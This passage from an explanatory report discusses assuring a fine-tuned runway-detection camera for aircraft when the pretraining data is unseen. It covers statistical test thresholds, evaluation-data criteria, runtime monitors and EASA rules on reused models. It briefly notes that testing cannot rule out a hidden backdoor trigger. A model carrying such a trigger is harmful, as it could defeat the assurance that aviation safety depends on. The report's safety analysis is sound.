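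S = (D, {m₁, …, mⱼ}, {τ₁, …, τⱼ})

where D is the evaluation dataset, each m is a measure of quality and each τ is its threshold. A system is acceptable if it meets every threshold. "System" here includes the code, the model, any instructions and the computer it runs on, so changing the instructions means running the tests again.

For the camera, D might be 1,000 images, each from a separate approach to a strip that the fine-tuning data did not include. The measure might be the share of images in which the camera misses the strip, with a threshold of 1%. (The camera's figures in this section are invented.)

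If the team accepts the camera when it misses at most 10 of the 1,000 strips, a camera with a true miss rate just above 1% would pass about 58% of the time. Alenezi calls a test statistically sound at level δ if an unacceptable system has at most a probability δ of passing. For a δ of 5%, the team could allow only 4 misses. A camera would then need a true miss rate of about 0.2% to pass 95% of the time.

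Trying many models weakens this protection. If the team tested 20 unacceptable cameras, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The final test therefore needs fresh images.

Most of the criteria now apply to the evaluation data:

- **Intent:** every requirement on the camera has images that test it.
- **Bias and sufficiency:** the images cover the operational domain, with enough in each important condition.
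- **Correctness and self-consistency:** the outlines of the strips are right, and labellers drew them by the same rule.
- **Robustness:** some images contain glare, dirt or camera faults.
- **Reliability:** nobody can change the images unnoticed, and none has reached the model's supplier.

The fine-tuning images still need checks, but a mistake in them is less serious if the evaluation data can expose it. A mistake in the evaluation data could let a dangerous camera pass. Alenezi's paper is a conceptual proposal and acknowledges that researchers have not adequately measured how much such practices improve results.

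### Can tests and limits replace knowledge of the data?

One view is that models whose training data cannot be inspected should not be used for the most dangerous functions. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) does not go that far, but it gives the main reasons for this view. The behaviour of such models in unpredictable conditions cannot be verified, and their limited transparency makes them hard to audit, trace and certify. Tests may also miss deliberate tampering. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) notes that good results on ordinary tasks cannot rule out a hidden trigger.

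Testing also becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. If the camera must cause a fatal accident on at most 1 approach in 10 million, the team would need about 30 million failure-free approaches to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit.

The other view is that developers can make up for unseen data with tests, monitoring and limits on use. After all, the team would still need all 30 million approaches if it had collected every training image itself, and networks trained on identical data can still behave differently.

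Developers can also examine what the network has learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) trains a network to locate points on a runway, then separates its internal representation into content, such as the runway's shape, and style, such as the lighting. The paper proposes that developers show that the network relies mainly on content, and monitor the same representation in flight for situations the model can't handle. Developers can do this without the pretraining data, but they need the model's internal values, which a company that sells access over the internet may not provide.

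Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs need their own tests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* cites evidence that fine-tuning can make a foundation model worse at recognising such inputs. If the pretraining data cannot be inspected, a monitor can compare new images only with the fine-tuning images, so it might raise alarms in conditions that the pretrained layers handle well.

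A limit on use helps only if something other than the model can check it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* defines an operational domain in which the aircraft is on the approach path to exactly one runway and the whole runway is visible. The aircraft's navigation system could check the first condition. The second is harder to check, because a failure to detect the runway on camera does not reliably indicate whether cloud is hiding it.

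The second view is convincing for functions whose acceptable failure rate is high enough for tests to measure. For the most dangerous functions, neither testing nor inspecting the data would be enough. The developers would need an independent safeguard, such as a conventional navigation system that rejects any strip position too far from the planned one.

Any such case also depends on the model staying the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that developers identify and version pretrained components, then decide whether each change needs a few targeted tests or a wider review. Developers cannot do this if a supplier updates an online model without notice.

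### What EASA asks of pretrained components

EASA's 2024 Concept Paper has a section on reusing trained models. Before using one, developers should compare its original purpose, operating conditions and performance with what the new system needs. They should also check that its documentation is adequate for the required assurance level. The remaining expectations depend on whether they change the model:

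| Subject | Off-the-shelf model, unchanged | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Data objectives | Apply to the test data | Nearly all apply to the developers' training, validation and test data |
| Objectives for training the model | Supplier's documents can satisfy many of them | Apply to the developers' own training |
| Functions the system does not use | Identify and deactivate them | Do the same for the original model |

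EASA therefore does not directly require developers to inspect the pretraining data. This is practical, but it makes the supplier's documents important. A public summary as general as OpenAI's would be weak evidence. The rules could also discourage useful fine-tuning, because a team that added 500 pictures of snowy strips would take on many more duties than one that used the model as supplied, even if the pictures made the camera safer.

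Developers can easily deactivate unused functions in a detector that also recognises dogs and cars by removing those outputs. This is much harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody has a complete list of what it can do.

EASA's initial position excludes machine learning at Levels A and B, so the camera would be ineligible at those levels even if its developers could inspect every image in the pretraining data.
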